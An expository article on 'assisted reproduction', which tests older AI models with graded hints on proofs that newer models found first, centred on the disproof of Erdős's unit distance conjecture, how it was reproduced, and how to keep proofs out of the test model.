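# Assisted reproduction of AI mathematical results as a measure of capability

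## What an assisted reproduction test is and what it is for

Assisted reproduction measures how close an AI system is to a mathematical result that another AI system found first. The tester takes a recent proof by one system (the source model), gives the same problem to a second, usually older or weaker system (the test model), and adds increasingly strong hints until the test model proves the result too. The amount of help the test model needs is the measure of its distance from the solution. The method is new, and most reproductions on record are single cases that people reported informally after an announcement. Controlled experiments with hints have mostly used questions with known answers rather than research results.

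Such a test is needed because of how AI companies present their mathematics. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. The model constructed sets of points with far more such pairs, at least n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ > 0. Quanta Magazine called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

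The announcement doesn't show how much better the model is than its predecessor. The predecessor might have found the same construction in one try out of twenty if anyone had asked it to, or it might never have come close. These possibilities imply very different rates of progress. OpenAI later measured how often its models succeed on the problem with different amounts of computing time. This helps assess models that sometimes succeed, but a model that never succeeds scores zero whether or not it came close.

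The complaint is common among mathematicians. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, observes that most of the evidence on AI mathematics does not come from controlled conditions, and that people announce successes but not failures and often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the human help. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, add the most relevant gap here, which is that nobody systematically runs different models on the newly solved problems, so "we do not know when AI models first became capable" of solving them.

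### Models, proofs and attempts

The systems are reasoning models, which are language models further trained to write out long chains of intermediate work before they answer. A language model is a program that learns from huge quantities of text to predict how a text continues. An open problem is a question to which nobody has published a complete answer. A proof is an argument that leads without gaps from accepted assumptions to a statement. A counterexample counts as a proof because it shows that a conjecture is false.

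Telling a correct proof from one that only looks correct is hard work. Feldman and Karbasi (2025), in *Gödel Test*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 five small unproved conjectures in combinatorial optimisation, and found its two wrong proofs plausible, even convincing, until they checked them in detail. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, removes most of this difficulty, since people then need only make sure that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. But a model may find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, often because Lean's library lacks a standard result the argument needs. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that scores from Lean alone may therefore substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

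A model's work also varies from one run to the next. An independent attempt starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the success rate is the share of independent attempts at one level of help that end in a correct proof. When Adamczewski and Bloom ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeatedly on some of Erdős's conjectures, with varying budgets and settings, it disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, disproved another in two of four, and proved a third in one of three, so a single attempt at the third would probably have failed.

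Elicitation means the prompts, tools and computing time that testers use to get a model to show what it can do. For example, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI got its model GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks, by telling it not to give up. This encouragement counts as elicitation because it has no mathematical content. A hint is any information beyond the problem statement that makes the proof easier to find, including a person's choice of which idea to pursue. The distinction is not always clear, since "don't give up" may also suggest that there is something to find.

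A test can also be contaminated, meaning that the proof or traces of it appear in the model's training data or in what the model can look up during the test. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid the most obvious form of contamination by using only problems that are still open, so there is no solution to copy. Assisted reproduction lacks that protection because its problem has a published, often famous, solution. The tester therefore needs a model whose training data ends before the proof appeared, and must keep the model off the internet.

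### The basic design

A test consists of one result, one test model, a fixed series of hints and a record of the first step in the series at which the model succeeds. Each step is called a hint level and reveals more than the one before.

In a test on the unit distance problem, for example, the model first attempts the problem with no mathematical information beyond its statement. The tester then gives an existence hint, telling the model that someone has solved the problem, followed by a direction hint, telling it that the conjecture is false and that it should look for a counterexample. For a stronger hint, the tester would point the model to Erdős's own construction, which is based on the Gaussian integers (numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers), and suggest replacing them with a richer number system. For an even stronger hint, the tester would name infinite class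 field towers, the tool from algebraic number theory that supplies the number systems in OpenAI's proof. At each level, the tester runs a batch of independent attempts and records the success rate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two older models both fail all twenty of their unaided attempts. One succeeds in twelve of twenty attempts once it has the direction hint, while the other keeps failing until the tester names the class field towers. Their unaided results are identical, but the hints show that the first model was missing little more than the fact that Erdős's guess was wrong, while the second was missing the central idea of the proof. The hint threshold, the hint level at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts, captures this difference in a single score.

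### What a pass-or-fail benchmark leaves out

The usual way to compare models is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which each answer passes or fails. Adamczewski and Bloom built a careful one from 68 conjectures, mostly Erdős's, all open as of August 2026. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two (3%). Four other models resolved none: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its update Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

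The four models that scored zero probably differ in ability. Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known question about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. GPT-5.5 is an older model from the same company as Sol. Some of the four may have been one idea away from solving several problems, and others far from solving any, but all of them would still score zero. Repeated attempts are an expensive way to detect such differences. Adamczewski and Bloom spent more than 220,000 dollars on runs with GPT-6 Astra, which brought its total to five, while 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced nothing.

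Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models at the top of the range. The First Proof project collects research problems that working mathematicians have solved but never posted online. Tao reports that four AI systems between them earned at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems in its second batch. Adamczewski and Bloom suspect that problems of this kind may no longer be hard enough for current systems. Once models can solve most of a benchmark, only the few remaining problems can separate them. Any single assisted reproduction test has the same ceiling, because a model that succeeds unaided needs no hints. But each time a stronger source model proves something new, testers gain a harder result to use.

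Direct evidence shows that hints can separate models that solve almost no problems unaided. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that, unaided, solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of the problems on AIME, an American school competition. When the models were given part of a worked solution, their scores spread apart and their order stayed roughly the same. One hinted attempt per problem ranked them about as well as five unaided attempts. The study used competition problems, so it remains an open question whether the same holds for a research proof that took a frontier model to find.

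Unlike assisted reproduction, open problems directly test whether an AI can produce new mathematics, which is what people want to know, and they don't require the tester to decide what to reveal. The result of an assisted test always depends partly on who wrote the hints, so the test is best seen as a supplement for cases where scores on the open-problem benchmark are all zero.

### From Tao's remark to December 2026

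The idea of grading a model by the help it needs predates these experiments. In September 2024, Tao tried OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and wrote in a post quoted by Feldman and Karbasi that it could reach a correct solution "if provided a lot of hints and prodding" but did not come up with the key ideas itself. He likened the experience to advising a mediocre graduate student, and said earlier models were closer to an incompetent one. He could therefore rank o1 above its predecessors by the help it needed, even though it still had to be given the key ideas. But his remark did not include a fixed list of hints, a count of attempts or a rule for marking, so others could not repeat the assessment.

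A year later, Feldman and Karbasi deliberately withheld hints. They gave GPT-5 a short description of each of five conjectures and one or two related papers, and it produced nearly correct proofs for three of them. On a strict definition, the choice of papers was also a hint, which shows how easy it is to give help unintentionally in a test designed to exclude it.

Others made the help explicit. van Adrichem and colleagues credit Zhou and colleagues with a 2025 evaluation that gave models tiered hints from a reference solution, which distinguished models that had all scored near zero. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures help in bits. Models try to recover the core idea of a recent research paper by asking multiple-choice questions of a guide that has access to that idea. An answer counts for more bits if the model had considered it less likely. For research proofs, *Stellar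 Colosseum* (2026) describes a system running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that, without internet access, arrived at the central architecture of the unit distance counterexample.

By December 2026 there are many results to reproduce. In September, Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had posed to an internal model. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and it passed every check (Rubinstein,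 *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample, by an internal Claude model, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Go Check Yourself rebuilt that proof and ran it through three separate Lean checkers without an error (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

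Much less is recorded about how these results came about. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also lists ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing time and statistics on the problems attempted, but not an earlier model's score on the same problems. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's own account at length. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas and steered the work to the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By the definition above, Alpöge's steering was a large hint. A tester who gives an older model the same hint and sees it fail learns something about the gap between that model and Claude, but giving it only the problem statement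 compares it with Claude and Alpöge together.

### The four tasks

An assisted reproduction test has four steps. First, the tester chooses a result whose proof is known to be correct and is recent enough that the test model cannot have learned it. Second, the tester writes hints in levels, each revealing more than the last, without giving away the central idea early through careless wording. Third, the model attempts the proof with the same prompts, tools and computing time at every level, and Lean or expert readers mark the attempts, following a rule fixed beforehand for correct proofs that take a different route from the original. Finally, the tester converts the success rates into a distance from the solution and must state how uncertain that distance is, since attempts on research problems cost hundreds of dollars each and testers will seldom have many.

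## Reproductions on record, beginning with the unit distance counterexample

The unit distance problem is the best-documented case of assisted reproduction. A publicly available model reproduced OpenAI's result soon after the announcement, and people argued openly about what this meant. Judging how much help the model had requires knowing what the proof contains, so this section starts with the mathematics.

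### The conjecture

The unit distance problem concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős noticed that a finer grid does better, because points can also be 1 apart diagonally. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives the example of a grid with spacing 1/5. A point well inside it has 12 neighbours at distance 1 instead of 4, because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4², and changing the signs or order of the two numbers gives other neighbours. With spacing 1/√65 there are 16, since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

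With the best spacing for each n, the grid yields about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. Since c/log log n goes to zero as n grows, although very slowly, the count grows only a little faster than n. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no other arrangement does essentially better. The conjecture has a strict and a loose version, and the difference matters for judging reproductions. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, gives Erdős's original, strict version, which says that the maximum is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some fixed C. The loose version, which OpenAI used, puts the maximum at n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) stands for any quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

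The best proven upper limit was much higher. Erdős derived a limit of order n^(3/2) from the fact that two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered it to n^(4/3) in 1984, and nobody has improved the exponent since. Nearly everyone expected the true value to be at the bottom of the remaining range, though Erdős offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had thought about the problem a little, but according to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. That companion paper, by nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), rewrites the proof and collects their reactions.

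For some fixed δ > 0, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) unit-distance pairs for infinitely many n, so they disprove both versions of the conjecture. The original proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon showed that δ = 0.014 works.

### How the counterexample works

The steps below follow the companion paper, which simplifies the model's own argument in a few places.

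The point (a, b) can be written as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Grid points then become Gaussian integers, up to scaling, and two points are 1 apart when their difference has absolute value 1. For example, 5 is prime among the ordinary integers but factors into (2 + i)(2 − i) among the Gaussian integers, and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1. Every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 splits into two mirror-image factors in this way. With t such primes, one can choose one factor of each, multiply the chosen factors together and divide the product by its mirror image. This gives 2^t different numbers of absolute value 1, each of which is a step of length 1 between two points of a fine enough grid. But each new prime is larger than the last and requires a finer grid, hence more points. The extra points cancel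 nearly all of the gain, leaving Erdős's bound.

The model replaced the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger number systems. A number field is the system one gets by adding a root of some polynomial to the fractions, along with every number that arithmetic then produces. Its degree is how many fractions it takes to specify an element. Adding i gives a field of degree 2, whose integers are the Gaussian integers. The proof uses fields of degree 2f, for larger and larger f. Each is made by adding i to a totally real field, which is one that stays inside the real numbers whichever root of its polynomial one uses. An element of the resulting field corresponds to a list of f complex numbers instead of a single one, so the field's integers form a grid in a space of f complex dimensions. Number theorists call such fields CM fields. They are convenient because if one number in an element's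 list has absolute value 1, all f of them do.

A larger field helps because a prime can split into more factors there. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime such as 101 splits into f mirror-image pairs of factors, so it gives 2^f choices instead of two. No larger primes are necessary, and the denominators stay the same size. Letting each factor appear up to k times raises the number of choices to (k + 1)^f.

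The factors in these larger systems are ideals, which are sets of numbers that behave like factors, and an ideal need not correspond to any single number. But ideals fall into a finite number h of classes, so by the pigeonhole principle at least (k + 1)^f / h of the choices share a class. Dividing each of these choices by a fixed one among them gives a number, and dividing that number by its mirror image gives a step of length 1. The construction therefore has at least (k + 1)^f / h steps.

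For this to grow exponentially in f, h must not grow too fast. The number h is at most the field's discriminant, a whole number that measures how widely spaced the field's integers are. The proof therefore needs a sequence of fields whose degrees grow without limit while their discriminants stay below r^(2f), for some fixed r. Then there are at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f steps, and one can make k as large as necessary.

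Such a sequence can be produced with a theorem proved by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich. Under their theorem, groups of a certain kind are infinite if they have d generators and at most d²/4 relations. Number theorists apply this to the symmetry group of the largest field that can be built in stages with only a few chosen primes contributing to the discriminant. If the group is infinite, the stages form an infinite tower of fields, each containing the one below. In the companion paper's example, the chosen primes are 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and 101 must split completely at every stage. The group then has 5 generators and at most 6 relations, which is below 5²/4 = 6.25, so the tower is infinite.

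The last part of the argument returns to the plane. For a fixed R, the window consists of all points of the f-dimensional grid whose coordinates have absolute value at most R. Adding any step to a point whose coordinates have absolute value at most R − 1 gives another point in the window, so the window contains many pairs that differ by a step. Each coordinate is a complex number, so keeping one and discarding the rest turns each grid point into a point on the plane. A step has absolute value 1 in every coordinate, so the two points of each pair are still exactly 1 apart, and no two grid points land on the same spot. The number of points is at most A^f for some constant A, while the number of pairs per point is at least about B^f for some constant B greater than 1. The number of pairs per point therefore grows at least as fast as the number of points raised to a fixed power δ.

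With the numbers in this example, δ is about 6 × 10^−38. Even with Sawin's δ of 0.014, the construction gives more unit-distance pairs than a square grid only when n is huge. Understanding AI drew a small arrangement made in a similar way, with 1,345 points and 5,916 pairs. A square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632 pairs.

Most of these ingredients were already in the literature. Number theorists had built towers with infinitely many completely split primes, and Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar pigeonhole argument for another purpose. The new step was to let the degree go to infinity, and Sawin explains why people had little reason to try it. The natural generalisation of Erdős's grid keeps one field and lets the window grow. This gives exactly Erdős's bound for every field, so nothing suggests that larger fields are better. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had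 briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree and found none. He had also considered letting the degree grow, but he calls it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, says a mathematician would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture even though Erdős had said he believed it, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to see that the towers exist. A hint can supply any of these, so they matter when judging the help the other models received.

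### What OpenAI asked its model

According to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the internal model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. OpenAI says this general-purpose reasoning model was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem, and that the company was evaluating it on a collection of Erdős problems.

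The exact prompt matters because asking for a counterexample, rather than whether the conjecture is true, tells the model which direction to pursue. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the team gave the model the conjecture and asked whether Erdős was right, which is a neutral question. However, the article does not quote the prompt. A critic, modetsolutions, also points out in *Weaponized Miscommunication* that people wrote the instruction that produced the prompt, picked the problem from a collection, and selected the run that worked.

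Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning for the companion paper, found that a significant majority of it went into constructing a counterexample. The decision to look for one, which had eluded most human experts, was the model's own if the prompt was neutral, but whoever wrote the prompt deserves part of the credit if it favoured a disproof. The outside mathematicians could not tell which was the case because they saw only an edited version of the reasoning. Scientific American's account is the most direct evidence, and it suggests that the prompt was neutral.

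Alon and colleagues say that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", after which people used OpenAI's coding system Codex to improve the exposition. Their account covers a single proof and doesn't give a success rate. OpenAI's chart plots success rates against computing time, and Understanding AI reads it as showing success in about half of attempts at the largest budget. By the definition of the hint threshold, the source model therefore only just reaches the unaided level, and with less computing time it would have needed a hint. A comparison with an older model has to use a fixed computing budget.

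### Xiao Ma's reproduction

Before the end of May, Xiao Ma, a postdoc at the University of Michigan, got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to disprove the conjecture too. Understanding AI reports only that the model had "a small hint". Erik Hoel, a writer and neuroscientist who read the whole transcript, gives more detail in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*. By his reading, Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to expand on one. Hoel considers this a minimal set of prompts that one could easily automate by telling the model that the problem has been solved, asking for ideas, and having it pursue each one to the end.

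Telling the model that a disproof was known gave it more help than it might seem. It revealed both that the problem had been solved and that the conjecture was false, and it removed one of the main obstacles on Bloom's list. Gowers observes that "look for a counterexample" takes only one bit to write down but was worth more than that here, because so few people thought the conjecture might be false.

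The request for profound ideas contains no mathematics, so it counts as elicitation. The request to expand on one idea is harder to classify because it depends on how Ma picked the idea. If Ma took the first one on the list, or the one the model rated highest, the choice added nothing. But Ma is a strong mathematician, and OpenAI's proof was already public. If Ma saw number fields on the list and recognised them as the right choice, that was a substantial hint. Hoel's automated version would avoid the need for a hint by expanding every idea, which would take about five times as much computing if there were five ideas. It would also need a way to tell the correct proof from four failed ones, and failed proofs by these models can look convincing.

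Hoel's account leaves out how many conversations Ma started, how long the model worked, and whether it could search the web. The last omission is the most worrying, because the proof was online by the time of Ma's attempt, and a model that could search and had been told a disproof exists could have found it. The model's training almost certainly ended before the proof existed, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was already in use when the companion paper's remarks were written. Hoel mentions no sign that the model found the proof online, and somebody reading the whole transcript would probably have noticed one.

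If the model did not look anything up, Ma's success shows that GPT-5.5 Pro can produce the result with this much help, and it might need less. What the success shows about how often the model would succeed depends on the number of attempts. If Ma tried only once, a success rate below 5% would be surprising. If Ma tried fifty times before it worked, or if many other people tried and didn't report their failures, we can't draw even that weak conclusion. For example, if the true rate were 1% and 200 people each made one attempt in the week after the announcement (both figures are invented), the chance of at least one success would be about 87%, and the successful transcript is the one that would circulate.

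The success also doesn't show how little help GPT-5.5 Pro needed. It might have found the disproof from the problem statement alone, without hints. Only a batch of unaided attempts could show this, and Hoel's essay describes none.

### Hoel, Brown and the missing controls

Hoel calls the result historic but objects to inferring from it that the new model must be a step up in capability. To support that inference, he argues, OpenAI would need controls showing that earlier models could not do the same. Without them, the company may have searched through many open problems until it solved one, this problem may have been unusually easy, or the improvement may have come from slightly better elicitation. He wants companies to check routinely whether existing models can replicate their new discoveries.

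Hoel's title refers to the Disney elephant who believes he can fly only while holding a magic feather. The feather here is being told that the problem has been solved. If the internal model differs from GPT-5.5 mainly in not needing to be told this, then all that training did little more than remove that need. Hoel also asks about GPT-5.4 and 5.3. He grants that some earlier version could never have found the disproof, but no one knows which.

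Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, responded to the point about GPT-5.5. Hoel paraphrases him as saying that the new model's real impact is to shift the intelligence curve, which makes such discoveries easier.

Brown and Hoel could both be right. Brown claims that the new model succeeds more often at a given level of help and a given budget, while Hoel points out that the comparison with the old model is missing. The internal model succeeds in roughly half of its unaided attempts at the largest budget. If GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded in 1% of attempts under the same conditions, the improvement would be very large, even though a hint can make up for it. Hoel's suspicion would be justified if the rate were 40%, and the announcement would then mostly reflect who happened to ask. Ma's one success is consistent with either rate.

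The suspicion about searching has some support. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, remarks in the companion paper that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A company that does this will report its successes, which will tend to be problems that were easier than their reputation suggested. This explains why the unit distance problem was solved before others on the list, but not why the internal model solved it before GPT-5.5 did. Either nobody had given GPT-5.5 the problem with enough computing time, or people had and it failed. These explanations have opposite implications for Brown's claim, and a control run would have shown which was right for only the cost of the computing.

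A researcher working on an open problem cannot truthfully give a model Hoel's hint that somebody has solved it, but could give the hint anyway, once with "the conjecture is true" and once with "the conjecture is false". This would at most double the work for each problem, so Hoel is right that the hint takes little effort to give. The greater burden is checking the answers, because a model told that a solution exists may produce one whether or not it is correct. Melanie Matchett Wood warns in the companion paper that AI will in many cases find it easier to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. Across hundreds of open problems, most of them beyond the model's reach, a false hint could create a great deal of checking for very few discoveries. That danger is much smaller for a problem that already has a published proof, which is one reason why a hinted success there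 is weaker evidence about open problems than Hoel suggests.

Hoel also asked why many more problems weren't being solved if models were so close to solving them. Many have been solved since, but OpenAI's October papers, the largest batch, again didn't report how an earlier model scored on the same problems. His question about which version could first have solved them is as open as it was in May.

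### Other models on the same problem

Claude Mythos, a restricted model Anthropic announced in April, provides another reproduction. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* relays an account from Anthropic employees, who gave the problem to several isolated copies of the model, each running in the company's coding tool Claude Code. The copies developed possible approaches, one copy summarised them, and further copies worked independently from that summary. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, and reportedly found OpenAI's solution as well.

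Passing ideas between copies is elicitation rather than a hint, since every idea comes from the model itself. The comparison with Ma's experiment is still loose, because Mythos was a competitor's most advanced model at the time, and its success is little evidence of what a weaker model can do. The word "often" implies several successful runs, but The Decoder doesn't report how many runs there were, how many failed, or whether the prompt mentioned that the conjecture was false. Sholto Douglas, an engineer at Anthropic, took the result as a sign of "serious overhang", meaning that existing models can make discoveries nobody has asked them for. Hoel makes the same point, though the two have opposite interests in how impressive the models look.

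Stellar Colosseum had no internet access, which rules out the simplest way of copying the counterexample. But it reached only the central architecture of the proof and did not complete it, so a strict marker would not count the attempt as a success.

The Mythos case raises a different grading problem. Litt judged its proof "a bit worse" than OpenAI's, but The Decoder doesn't explain in what way. Results that all "disprove Erdős's conjecture" can differ a lot in strength. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote a one-page disproof of only the strict version. According to Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, which presents a Lean version, Alpöge's proof constructs, for every constant C, sets of n points with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances.

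This contradicts what Erdős wrote in 1946. But the extra exponent can still shrink to zero as n grows, so this does not disprove the loose version. Alpöge gave up the fixed δ to use more elementary tools. The fields in the one-page proof come from adding i and the square roots of more and more primes to the rational numbers. Their discriminants grow too fast for a fixed δ, but one can write them down directly, without Golod and Shafarevich's criterion.

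A test model that finds Alpöge's argument has discovered the move to fields of growing degree without using the infinite tower. Whether this counts as a reproduction depends on the statement the tester chose. The prompt "disprove Erdős's conjecture" leaves the question open, but Morrison's formal version in Lean settles it by requiring the fixed δ.

### Other AI proofs

Much less is on record for other results. Most of the public information describes the help the source model had. Testers can use it to decide what to give the test model, but it is not a reproduction.

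Scientific American attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture to encouragement alone. One control would be to give GPT-5.5 the same encouragement and computing time and count how often it succeeds. If it did well, the newer model's advantage would lie largely in persistence or in someone having asked it to try. If it failed every time, the hints it needed to succeed would show how far it was from a proof.

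Reproducing human results can also test a model's capability, although the test is slightly different. The sum-product conjecture says, roughly, that a finite set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Bloom, Sawin, Carl Schildkraut and Dimitri Zhelezov found a counterexample over the real numbers. If a model later disproved the conjecture too, its success would give some indication of how far it was from that proof, but there would be no source model with which to compare its success rate or computing time.

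An Anthropic result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function comes closer to having such a baseline. Jarred, who ran the session, mostly sent Claude encouragement such as "keep going", which Anthropic thinks helped the model overcome some early scepticism that it could make progress. Once Claude had the result, it had subagents, which are copies of the model working on separate tasks, check the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. This was meant to catch errors, but a subagent that tries to prove a known result is also attempting a reproduction, with the large advantage of knowing exactly what to prove. If Anthropic recorded how many subagents succeeded in proving the result again, and how much computing each one used, giving the same task to an older Claude model would provide a proper controlled comparison.

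## Choosing a result and keeping its proof away from the test model

A result suits an assisted reproduction test if its proof is correct, is short enough to mark, and can be split into steps that hints can reveal one at a time. The proof must also be newer than the test model's training data. Few AI results meet all these conditions, and those that do are a biased sample, because companies publish the problems their models solved.

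### What makes a result usable

If a published proof is wrong, we can't learn anything about a test model from its failure to reproduce it. Within days of its October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The safest choice is therefore a result with a Lean proof and a formal statement short enough to check by eye. One example from the release is a theorem that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library.

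That theorem is also a poor choice because its paper is 199 pages long. A test model might find a different argument of similar length and fail to write it in Lean, and an expert would then have to read all of it. A paper's page count can also understate the length of the full proof. The same release contains a 62-page paper that solves Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. That paper depends on two other new papers from the release. A tester would have to either give the test model the theorems from those two papers, which is a large hint, or expect it to prove them as well.

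A tester can reveal each main step of the unit distance proof separately, from the search for a counterexample to the towers of fields. An explicit counterexample, such as the one to the Jacobian conjecture, is much easier to check but harder to reveal in steps. Once the model knows that the conjecture is false, the tester has little left to reveal except pieces of the answer.

Cost also matters, because the test model needs about as much computing as the source model had. With less, a failure may only reflect the smaller budget. OpenAI puts the average October result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports, citing the company, that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. At that price, a university group could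 afford a batch of twenty attempts at several hint levels, though not for many results.

### How a proof can reach the test model

The most obvious way for the proof to reach the test model is through its training data. Using a dated version of a model whose training data ended before the proof appeared guards against this. A product name alone doesn't identify the version, because a company can change the model it offers under that name.

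The proof's publication date is often too late a cutoff, because news reports and rumours may appear earlier and act as hints. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The papers followed 15 days later. A model trained on text from those two weeks could not have learned the proofs from the papers, but could have learned that many old problems had recently been solved, which is a weak hint that any one of them has a solution. Testers should therefore choose a model whose training data ends before the first public mention of the result. They can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, what it knows about the problem's status. If it knows of a solution, the test is void. If it says it knows of none, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen one.

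Earlier work on a problem is not contamination as long as the source model had it too. Following Tao, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from repeating a solution already in the literature to combining known techniques in a way that can amount to real research. The proof may use a paper that appeared after an older model's training ended, but giving the model that paper would reveal that it matters. FrontierMath Erdős suggests a better solution, giving every model an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A library that ends just before the result was announced would fill the gap without pointing to any particular paper.

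Of the ways a proof can reach the test model, live web search is the easiest to block and the most damaging to allow. *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that a version of xAI's Grok 4 that searches the web readily often found write-ups of the problems it was supposed to solve. This can also happen with problems that people believe to be open. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers publicised GPT-5 solutions to Erdős problems that turned out to have solutions in the literature already, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls. In FrontierMath Erdős, the model works in a container without network access, and its proof is checked in a second offline container.

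User data is harder to control. People paste drafts and proofs into chatbots, and some of this text may end up in the training data of later models. It has no publication date, so a cutoff based on published papers doesn't exclude it. The tester can choose a model whose training ended before anyone had the proof. It also helps to run the test through accounts whose data the company doesn't train on, because the hints could otherwise enter the next model's training data.

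When the cutoff is uncertain, a tester can change the problem so that a memorised proof no longer fits, but this is difficult with research results. If the tester asks for n points with many pairs at distance 1 and many others at distance 2, for example, a model that remembers the unit distance proof can place a copy of the arrangement, enlarged to twice its size, beside the original. A variant that does require new work may be harder or easier than the original problem, so the source model would have to attempt it as well.

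The tester can also search the output for signs that the model has seen the proof, such as unusual terms, a citation of a paper it should not know, or an unexplained choice of numbers. If a model proposed the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 for its tower and required 101 to split, without first calculating that these work, it would probably be repeating the published example. Finding no such signs is weaker evidence that the model has not seen the proof, because a model can absorb an idea without its wording.

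### Unsolved problems and withheld knowledge

FrontierMath Erdős avoids most of these difficulties because its problems had no known solutions when Bloom chose them from the 652 then open on the Erdős problems website. Training data that ends before August 2026 therefore cannot contain a solution to any of them. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, expects solutions to enter training data eventually and plans to monitor how much of a problem this becomes. Solving an open problem also does not necessarily require a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

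The benchmark is also a good source of results for assisted reproduction. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures with one attempt per problem. Both have fixed statements in Lean, and the four other models failed on both with the same tools and budget. A tester could start giving those four models hints right away, because much of the preparation is already done.

Researchers who train their own small models can remove the relevant knowledge from the training data instead of relying on dates. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, asked whether a language model could discover the number zero. They converted most numbers in a collection of web text into words, removed the documents that still contained digits or mathematical symbols, and trained a model on the rest. The model was the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI system with 124 million parameters. To check the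 filter, they measured how well the model predicted arithmetic problems. It did much worse than a model trained on unfiltered text, as expected if it had seen hardly any arithmetic.

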